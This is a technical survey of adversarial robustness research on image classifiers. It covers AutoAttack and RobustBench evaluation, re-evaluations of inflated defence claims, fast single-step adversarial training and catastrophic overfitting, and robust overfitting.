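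Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, or 16/255 under the usual CIFAR-10 budget. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. It does the same if the highest loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size. The large early steps explore the allowed range before smaller ones refine the result. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks.

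The two versions of APGD differ in the loss they try to raise. The first uses cross-entropy, which fails when a network is extremely confident. Take three classes with scores of 5, 3 and 1, where the first class is correct. Softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.87, and the loss is 0.14. If the network's developer multiplies every score by 100, no label changes, but the loss falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷ and the computer rounds its gradient to zero. The second version uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

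DLR = −(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example, this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive only when the network gets the label wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that pushes the image toward one chosen wrong class, and runs it for nine classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

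The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas APGD raises the loss as far as it can within the budget. FAB succeeds if the perturbation it finds is no larger than ε. It also uses gradients, but it works on some networks where the gradient of the loss is useless. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that uses no gradients, so a defence that merely hides its gradients does not stop it. It makes random changes to the image and uses the class scores to decide which ones to keep, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

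An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, because a single success proves that it isn't. RobustBench runs the attacks one after another, each only on the images that every earlier attack failed to break. An image that none of them breaks has been tested with a total of 1,900 steps of the three gradient-based attacks and 5,000 queries of the fourth.

The table gives Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 networks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 or 0.031. Each attack column shows the accuracy that remains after that attack alone.

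| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
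| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On the two networks at the top, the three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same result, and combining them makes little difference. The other networks show why AutoAttack needs different kinds of attack. The cross-entropy attack barely lowered the level-set network's accuracy, while the attack using the DLR loss halved it. FAB failed on every image against k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that makes the gradient chaotic by keeping only the largest outputs of each layer and setting the rest to zero. Square Attack lowered that network's accuracy the most, and the combined figure is almost two points lower because different attacks succeeded on different images.

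### How far published claims fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, mostly using the original developers' weights. It lowered the published robust accuracy of 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. For the other network, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the developers had obtained with an attack that restarted PGD 180 times and needed far more computation. AutoAttack also lowered all nine published figures for randomised defences, in one case from 47.6% to 9.92%.

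Adversarial training held up well in this re-evaluation. Mądry and colleagues originally reported 45.8% accuracy for their wide CIFAR-10 network against 20 steps of PGD. Croce and Hein list the published figure as 47.04%, the value from the TRADES comparison, and measured 44.04%, which is still the network's score on RobustBench. The 2018 result was therefore about two or three points too high, depending on which published figure is used, while several newer defences that had claimed to beat it turned out to be much weaker. TRADES lost a little over three points, so its lead over the 2018 network stayed at about nine points.

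Even TRADES can produce masked gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β, according to evidence cited in *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of work on robustness testing.

### Which defences RobustBench accepts

AutoAttack is reliable for ordinary networks but not for every defence, so Croce and colleagues restricted which classifiers may enter RobustBench. A classifier must always give the same output for the same image, must not run an optimisation loop to classify each image, and must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input.

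Each restriction addresses an obstacle that Athalye and colleagues had described. Zero gradients disable three of AutoAttack's four components, and the smooth approximation needed to get around this has to be tailored to the defence. Randomness makes gradients noisy. It also makes robust accuracy harder to define, because a network may label the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. An optimisation loop makes calculating gradients very difficult or computationally demanding. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust.

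The restrictions exclude diffusion purification, one of the main alternatives to adversarial training. A purification defence adds noise to each incoming image to drown out any perturbation, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and classifies the result. The added noise is random, and the many denoising steps cause much the same problem as an optimisation loop. Purification is also slow. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports 4 to 47 seconds per ImageNet image for earlier methods and 1.08 seconds for its own.

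They report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255, and call it a record for both purification and adversarial training. It isn't a record for adversarial training, because *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) had already cited 59.56% for the best network on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard. Purification scores also need more caution than most. *Auto-ART* describes work showing that faulty gradients and testing only one random run per image had inflated these scores, and that defences that take a majority vote over several runs collapsed too.

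Leaving out these defences could bias the leaderboard, because even one that truly worked would not appear on it. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this and intend to lift the restrictions if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds. For now, they prefer a narrower leaderboard to one full of inflated scores. The RobustBench website likewise argues that adaptive attacks are valuable but slow and impossible to standardise, and that a fixed test can be accurate only if it limits what it tests.

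Developers must also publish a paper about their method and share the network's weights with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. An entry without weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

### "AutoAttack" and "best known" accuracy

RobustBench lists each network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack alone and its "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest that AutoAttack or any other valid evaluation has found. The leaderboard ranks networks by the best known figure, which is the better estimate because each evaluation gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the lowest bound is the closest to it.

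AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. A black-box attack shouldn't add much to strong white-box ones, so a large further drop suggests that the gradients are misleading. The rule came from the k-Winners-Take-All network, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one helped lower the network's accuracy to 7.40%. On a different network with the same defence, the adaptive attack by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues lowered accuracy to 0.16%.

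In the 2 April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ε = 8/255, the two figures differ for 16 of 99 networks. For 11 of these, the difference is at most 0.13 points and comes from one extra attack that the developers ran. The difference exceeds one point for only four networks, k-Winners-Take-All and the three in the next table. AutoAttack therefore seems accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks, although equal figures may only mean that nobody has tried a stronger attack.

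### MeanSparse and the neural ODE defence

The three networks in this table each consist of an adversarially trained network with an added component. All figures are from RobustBench.

| Added component | Original network, best known | Modified network, AutoAttack | Modified network, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
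| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Amini and colleagues add MeanSparse after training. They pass the training set through the network once and record the mean and standard deviation of each channel, the group of values that one filter produces. MeanSparse then replaces any value close enough to its channel's mean with that mean and leaves other values unchanged. If the mean is 0.5 and the band extends 0.2 to either side, every value from 0.3 to 0.7 becomes 0.5. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. Clean accuracy on the first network they modified fell only from 93.27% to 93.24%.

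Inside the band, the output is constant and the gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues gave this as a reason for adding the component only after training, since it would otherwise block the training signal. It also blocks the signal that a gradient-based attack needs. RobustBench lists a second evaluation in which APGD used an approximate gradient for this component, a type of remedy Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. On the larger network, accuracy fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, a difference of 218 test images. MeanSparse had appeared to add 1.57 points to the leaderboard's best network, but in the second evaluation the modified network scored 0.61 points lower than the original. Both networks' scores are upper bounds, so this doesn't prove that MeanSparse does harm, but the results no longer provide evidence that it helps.

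The neural ODE defence replaces part of a network with a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation numerically. Under AutoAttack it scored nearly five points higher than the underlying network, but perturbations that APGD had computed on the underlying network removed the whole gain. Attacking a different network should not work better than attacking the defence directly, and this is one of the warning signs from 2018. The defence's final score is again below the underlying network's, though its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher.

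### The claim and re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A much larger correction concerned a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) first tested without adversarial training. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, they gave a classifier several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and shifts. They also combined predictions from several layers of the network, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves predictions from earlier layers mostly correct. The combining rule, CrossMax, limits the influence of any single overconfident prediction.

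They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, close to or above the best adversarially trained networks of the time. Adding light adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%. They also found that perturbations against their classifier looked meaningful to people. For example, an image altered to be classified as "cat" gained cat-like features. They took this as a further sign of robustness, since ordinary classifiers can usually be fooled by changes that look like noise.

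Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier with the released code and first ran AutoAttack, under which accuracy was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. An adaptive attack that accounted for the randomness and CrossMax, both of which masked the gradients, reduced accuracy to about 11% and 14%. They used only 100 test images, but the resulting standard error of about three points is far too small to explain the drop of about 50 points on CIFAR-10.

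The result applies to the version without adversarial training. The larger networks behind the 72% figure and the adversarially trained networks were not public, so the re-evaluation doesn't directly test the claims of 78% and 51%.

A simple check would have exposed the problem earlier. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues built an altered classifier in which every image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on it. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures were weak evidence of robustness. They also conclude that meaningful-looking perturbations do not prove robustness. Many robust networks have them, but so did this defence and an earlier one that adaptive attacks had broken.

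Attacks can contain errors too. The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug, found by Fort, that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. The corrected version saves the attacked images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original defence.

### Incomplete evaluations

AutoAttack remained the usual test in 2026, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. But some researchers use PGD alone or only part of AutoAttack.

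Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, studied whether the course of a PGD attack reveals how robust a network is. He trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Their average losses rose along similar curves, although their robust accuracies under a 20-step attack with a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. The comparison is weak because he recorded the curves with a budget of 0.1, at which the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar curves are unsurprising. The experiment gives better evidence of how much a PGD score depends on the budget, since doubling it lowered the first network's accuracy by almost 65 points. Durgule did not run AutoAttack, so his results can't be used to determine how far PGD overestimated either network's robustness.

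Partial versions of AutoAttack save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB, which rarely added anything for its networks, and attacks a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. The resulting scores are about 0.5 points higher than on RobustBench. This difference hardly matters when every network in a comparison is tested the same way, but it is often larger than the gap between neighbouring entries near the top of the leaderboard.

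## Cheaper ways to recompute perturbations

Evaluation requires attacking the test set only once, but adversarial training requires attacking every batch throughout training. These attacks take up most of the training computation, so several groups have tried to get the same robustness with fewer or shorter attacks.

### The cost of one training step

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the work in one training update in forward passes. A forward pass runs a batch through the network to get its predictions. The backward pass then works back from the loss, computing gradients for each layer's weights and for its input. Each of these two sets of gradients takes about as much work as a forward pass, so an ordinary update takes the work of about three forward passes. An attack step takes the work of only two, because the weights stay fixed and their gradients aren't needed.

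The table shows their count for a TRADES update with ten attack steps.

| Part of the update | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Predictions on the unaltered images, which the attack tries to change | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, at two each | 20 |
| Predictions on the unaltered and attacked images, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass to the weights through both sets of predictions | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

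The update takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and the attack accounts for 21 of the 27 passes. Reusing the first set of predictions in the loss would save one pass. The 2018 loss of Mądry and colleagues needs no predictions on unaltered images, so by the same count it takes 23 passes with ten attack steps, 17 with seven and 5 with one.

### Free adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, removed the separate attack steps. The backward pass of an ordinary update already computes gradients with respect to the input of nearly every layer, and continuing it to the image takes little extra work. One backward pass can therefore supply the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation.

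One attack step per update is too few for a strong attack, so the method trains on each batch m times in a row. Each time, it adds the current perturbation to the images, computes the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights and the images, and updates the weights. It then moves every colour value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss and clips the perturbation to the budget. The next batch starts from the previous batch's final perturbation. To keep the number of updates the same as in ordinary training, the method makes only 1/m as many passes through the dataset.

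Each perturbation in this method is slightly out of date because it was computed with the weights from before the latest update. The first update on each new batch, which is one update in eight when m = 8, is worse because it uses perturbations computed for different images.

On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-32-10 with m = 8 took 785 minutes to train, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Its accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack was 46.82%, compared with 45.84% for the PGD-trained network. Its clean accuracy was 85.96%, about one point lower than the PGD-trained network's. Fewer repetitions gave a weaker defence. With m = 2, clean accuracy was 91.45%, but robust accuracy was 33.92%.

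### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to FGSM training in *Fast is better than free*. Mądry and colleagues had found that this training gave no robustness to PGD. Like FGSM, the free method takes steps of size ε, but it starts them from an existing perturbation instead of the original image. Wong and colleagues guessed that the free method worked because of this starting point, and that a random one would work as well.

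The method draws a random change between −8/255 and +8/255 for each colour value, computes one gradient, moves each change by 10/255 in the direction that increases the loss, and clips the result to the ±8/255 limit. For example, if the gradient is positive, a change of −6/255 becomes +4/255, while a change of +3/255 would reach +13/255 and is clipped to +8/255. The method then updates the weights as usual on the perturbed images.

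The table gives their results for PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network much smaller than the WideResNets above. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
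| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

In Wong and colleagues' own table, PGD training gave 4.6 points more robust accuracy than their method, which doesn't support their claim that the method is as effective as PGD training. Their method did match the figures earlier papers published for PGD training, but those came from different networks and training schedules.

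The paper's best-known result is a network that reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes. On the same hardware, the original code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes and that of Shafahi and colleagues took 674. Most of the speedup came from Wong and colleagues' use of a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic, and a learning rate that rises and falls once over a short run. With the same changes, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17.5 minutes and the free method in 17.4, so the single-step attack itself made training about 2.8 times faster.

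Single-step training had a larger speed advantage over the free method on ImageNet. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, it took 12 hours on four graphics cards, while the free method took 52. Robust accuracy was similar, at 30.18% for single-step training and 31.08% for the free method, but clean accuracy was five points lower with single-step training.

The free method looks less robust under AutoAttack. The table shows RobustBench scores for a budget of 8/255, including one for a network trained with GradAlign, a later single-step method.

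| Method | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| GradAlign | PreActResNet-18 | 79.84% | 43.93% |
| Random-start FGSM | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| Free | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |

The free network scores 2.6 points below the PGD-trained network of the same architecture, although Shafahi and colleagues had measured it slightly ahead under PGD. Random-start FGSM, with a much smaller network, scores higher than the free method. Its score is also close to that of Mądry and colleagues, but the two differ in network and schedule as well as attack, so the comparison can't show that one step is nearly as good as seven.

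### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the single-step runs above ended with no robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network first becomes fairly robust, and then its accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to zero. Robust overfitting is a different, slower decline that also affects multi-step training.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the training set, test accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who monitored only FGSM accuracy would have concluded that the network had become much more robust.

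Early in training, the loss is close enough to linear within the perturbation budget for a single gradient step to work well. Before the collapse, PGD never reached an average loss more than 1.05 times that of FGSM. But training lowers the loss only at the point FGSM finds, and it can do this by making the loss surface more curved. Tramèr and colleagues had tried to prevent this failure with fixed networks.

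Suppose the loss along the straight line from an image to its FGSM version is 0.2 + 0.4t − 0.05t², where t is the distance from the original image in units of 1/255 and runs from 0 to 8. The slope at the original image is positive, so FGSM moves the full distance to t = 8, where the loss is back to 0.2. PGD with steps of 2 moves to t = 2 and then to t = 4, where the loss peaks at 1.0. With two classes, a loss that high means the network predicts the wrong label. FGSM training would use only the image at t = 8, which the network already classifies confidently, so it would do nothing to lower the peak.

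Wong and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this explanation. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the changes to individual pixel values tended to lie between zero and the limit of the budget, whereas on a network that hadn't collapsed they were mostly near the limit.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

gradient alignment = the average of cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) )

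Here η is a random perturbation within the budget. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data, after which the gradient at the original image contained almost no information about the gradient elsewhere in the budget.

The same failure occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. One filter became an edge detector that greatly amplified small noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

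### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought a random start prevents the collapse by making the perturbations more varied. Without a random start, FGSM changes almost every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, and they suggested that the network then becomes robust only to changes of that size.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD training but pushing every value of the final perturbation to +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so perturbations from inside the budget are unnecessary. The free method is further evidence, because it gave robust networks at 8/255 even though, as published, it only ever changes a value by −ε, 0 or +ε. Its perturbations start at zero and change by the full ε each time.

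Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. Some values start on the wrong side of zero and never reach the edge. For a step size α and an image with d values, the typical ℓ2 length is at most:

√d · √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the perturbation from a random start has a length of about √d × 7.1/255, while the one from FGSM on the original image has a length of √d × 8/255. The curvature of the loss affects a shorter step less. If this is why the random start helps, a shorter step without any randomness should work too. FGSM from the original image with a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start. This is good evidence for the explanation, at least at ε = 8/255.

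A random start only delays the collapse to a higher perturbation budget. Random-start training still collapsed to 0% at a budget of 10/255. The free method and two-step PGD training also collapsed, at higher budgets than plain FGSM.

### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

penalty = λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ]

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. The penalty keeps the loss nearly linear within the budget, so a single step works well. It compares only the directions of the gradients, so it doesn't force the gradients to be small.

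GradAlign prevented the collapse at every budget up to 16/255, in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 passes through the data. At 6/255 and below, all the methods performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, so GradAlign is useful mainly at larger budgets. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign was unnecessary.

The penalty slows training because it contains gradients, so computing its gradient requires differentiating through a backward pass. This made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone, which uses up much of the time that the single-step attack saves.

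### Attacking only some of the images

Another way to save computation is to run the multi-step attack on fewer images. Earlier methods chose images with a high loss or a small margin, where the margin is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the other classes. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) object in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that these measures describe the network only at the image itself. An image can have a low loss and a large margin even if small changes to it raise the loss steeply.

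The AGAT method makes an altered copy of each image by operations such as flipping, shifting and erasing a patch. It divides the change in the network's class scores by the size of the change in the image, and ranks the images in the batch by the result. The top 20% or 30% go through ten-step PGD, and the rest stay unaltered.

The experiments used PreActResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and measured robust accuracy with 50 steps of PGD, but not with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, attacking a selected 20% of each batch gave 38.49% robust accuracy, compared with 31.95% for a random 20% and 36.09% for attacking every image. On CIFAR-100, attacking 30% gave 18.74%, compared with 14.21% for attacking every image.

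The comparison with random selection suggests that the ranking picks useful images, but the full PGD training baseline is weak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 50.48% from ten-step PGD training with the same architecture and budget, 14 points more than the baseline here. AGAT's result is also well below the 46.06% that Wong and colleagues got from a single step. AGAT's gains may disappear with a properly tuned training schedule.

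The time savings are uneven too. Attacking a fifth of the images should cut the number of forward passes by about 60%, even with two extra passes for the ranking. But training time on CIFAR-10 fell only from 18.7 minutes with full PGD to 16.1. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 36.6 to 16.0 minutes, but the two datasets have the same number of images at the same size, and nothing in the method explains why full PGD training took twice as long on CIFAR-100. Choosing images by margin took about 100 minutes on CIFAR-10, five times as long as attacking them all.

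### What training loses with a weaker attack

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the cheap attack and change the loss. With z for the class scores on the original image and z′ for those on the attacked image, they use the fact that cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores with limited curvature:

L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇L(z) + ¼ ‖z′ − z‖²

Training then minimises the right-hand side. Suppose the first of two classes is correct, and an attack changes their scores from (2, 0) to (0, 1). The loss on the attacked image is 1.31, and the bound is 0.13 + 0.36 + 1.25 = 1.74. Most of the bound comes from the last term, which penalises any change in the scores, much as TRADES penalises changes in the predicted probabilities.

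They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes with perturbations of up to 8/255, and tested every network with AutoAttack. The clean accuracies and times in the table are for the original losses.

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack, original loss | AutoAttack, with bound | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 75.99% | 41.38% | 42.82% | 0.30 |
| Random-start FGSM | 84.32% | 43.34% | 38.48% | 0.86 |
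| GradAlign | 82.93% | 45.75% | 47.33% | 3.02 |
| FGSM with stored starts | 81.48% | 48.41% | 48.35% | 0.89 |
| PGD, ten steps | 81.53% | 48.33% | 49.91% | 2.34 |
| TRADES, ten steps | 82.11% | 50.16% | – | 3.50 |

The bound added about 1.5 points to three of the methods but lowered their clean accuracy by one to three points. It made random-start FGSM almost five points worse. You and Lee think this is because the attack often finds poor perturbations, and smoothing the loss around them doesn't help.

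The table gives a fairer estimate than RobustBench of how much robust accuracy is lost by training with a weak attack, because it uses the same network and test throughout. Replacing ten PGD steps with one random-start step lowered robust accuracy by five points and cut training time by 63%. GradAlign recovered about half of the lost accuracy but took longer than PGD.

*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) starts FGSM from each image's saved perturbation, which spreads the attack's steps over many passes through the data. This method matched PGD in well under half the time. However, it needs extra memory to store the perturbations, as *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) points out. Storing one per image takes about 154 million numbers for CIFAR-10, but more than 190 billion for the 1.28 million training images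 of ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels.

Training with a weak attack loses more robust accuracy as the perturbation budget grows. At a budget of 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped random-start training before it collapsed and still got only 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

With a single-step attack, the training loss is also an unreliable measure of robustness, because it looks best just after a collapse. Wong and colleagues therefore ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each pass and stopped training when accuracy under this attack suddenly dropped. For FGSM from the original image, this saved a network with 38.86% robust accuracy but only 71.14% clean accuracy because training had ended so early.

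## Robust overfitting and the value of extra real images

Multi-step training is much less prone to sudden collapse, but robustness on the training images carries over poorly to new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network with PGD until it fitted the attacked CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly. It classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, but only 47% of attacked ones. They suggested that 50,000 images may be enough to learn ordinary classification but too few to learn robust classification.

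### The Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues proved that such a gap exists for a simple kind of artificial data. Each data point x is a list of d numbers with a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

x = y · θ* + noise

The learner doesn't know θ*, a fixed list of d numbers with an ℓ2 length of √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise in each number is independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ equal to a small constant times d^¼. When d is large, the noise in any single number is larger than the signal, but a classifier can combine all d numbers.

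A single example is enough to learn, with high probability, a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error. For robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of fixed size ε ≤ 1/4, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough, and every learning method needs at least a constant times ε²√d / log d. With fewer, the expected robust error is almost 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ* is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. The learner sees one example and uses y · x as the weights of a linear classifier. For a new point with label +1, the score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is almost never negative. An attacker with ε = 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is about 40,700, mostly because of noise, so the attack lowers the score by about 10,200 and the classifier mislabels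 roughly half the points.

If the learner averages y · x over four examples, the noise in the weights halves. The attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400, leaving an average of 4,600 with a standard deviation of 1,350, and errors become rare again. Noise in the weights does little harm on ordinary points because it mostly cancels out, but an attacker can exploit the noise in every weight. With n examples, the noise in each weight is σ/√n, so n must exceed about ε²σ² to keep the attack weaker than the signal, and σ² grows like √d.

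This example uses one particular classifier. The proof that every learning method needs many examples goes as follows.

1. Draw each entry of θ* from a standard normal distribution and show the learner n examples. Given these examples, a new point with label +1 follows a normal distribution centred on some list z, and a point with label −1 follows the same distribution centred on −z.
2. With few examples, the entries of z are small. Their typical size is √(n / (σ² + n)).
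3. If even the largest entry of z is no bigger than ε, the attacker can subtract z from every +1 point and add it to every −1 point. Both classes then have exactly the same distribution, and no classifier can do better than guessing.
4. The largest of d standard normal values is about √(2 log d), so the attack works as long as n is below roughly ε²σ² / (2 log d).

The attacker needs only one perturbation per class and doesn't have to know the classifier. More computation or a better algorithm can't help the defender, because the training examples don't contain enough information.

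### Where images differ from the model

Photographs don't satisfy the model's assumptions. Neighbouring pixels are strongly related, while the model's noise is independent for each value. Pictures of ships also don't scatter evenly around one average ship. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes that restates the result, cites evidence that real data lie close to a low-dimensional surface. Salvatore and colleagues' estimate of 10 to 20 dimensions for photographs of one class agrees with this. We therefore can't conclude from √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, that robust classification needs 55 times as many images.

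Schmidt and colleagues also showed that the size of the gap depends on the kind of data. In their second model, every number is either +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But rounding every number to +1 or −1 first removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a classifier that does this needs only one example for robustness too. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed layer that works like rounding greatly reduced the number of MNIST training images a network needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

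The theorem therefore shows only that a gap is possible. Experiments on SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits, provide evidence that the gap exists for real images. When Schmidt and colleagues trained on increasingly large subsets, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely lowers test accuracy, even after the network fits every training image. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can lower robust test accuracy. They repeated the 2018 recipe on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust accuracy against ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end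 of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

They called this decline robust overfitting. The table gives their results for ℓ∞ perturbations, converted from error rates to accuracies. The final figures are averages over the last five passes.

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
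| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is less certain than the others because it comes from further training a network that another group released, and its final accuracy varied by about nine points. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, the fall was only 2.7 points.

Rice and colleagues found the same decline with smoother learning rate schedules, so the sudden cut in the learning rate doesn't explain it, despite the timing. The smoother schedules also had lower peaks in accuracy. Wider networks reached higher peaks, but their accuracy still fell afterwards, so network size doesn't explain the decline either.

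They then tried standard remedies for overfitting on PreActResNet-18. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty discourages large weights. Cutout hides a random patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The last remedy adds 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier. Early stopping ends training when robust accuracy on a small set of held-out images peaks.

| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy when training ends |
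|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

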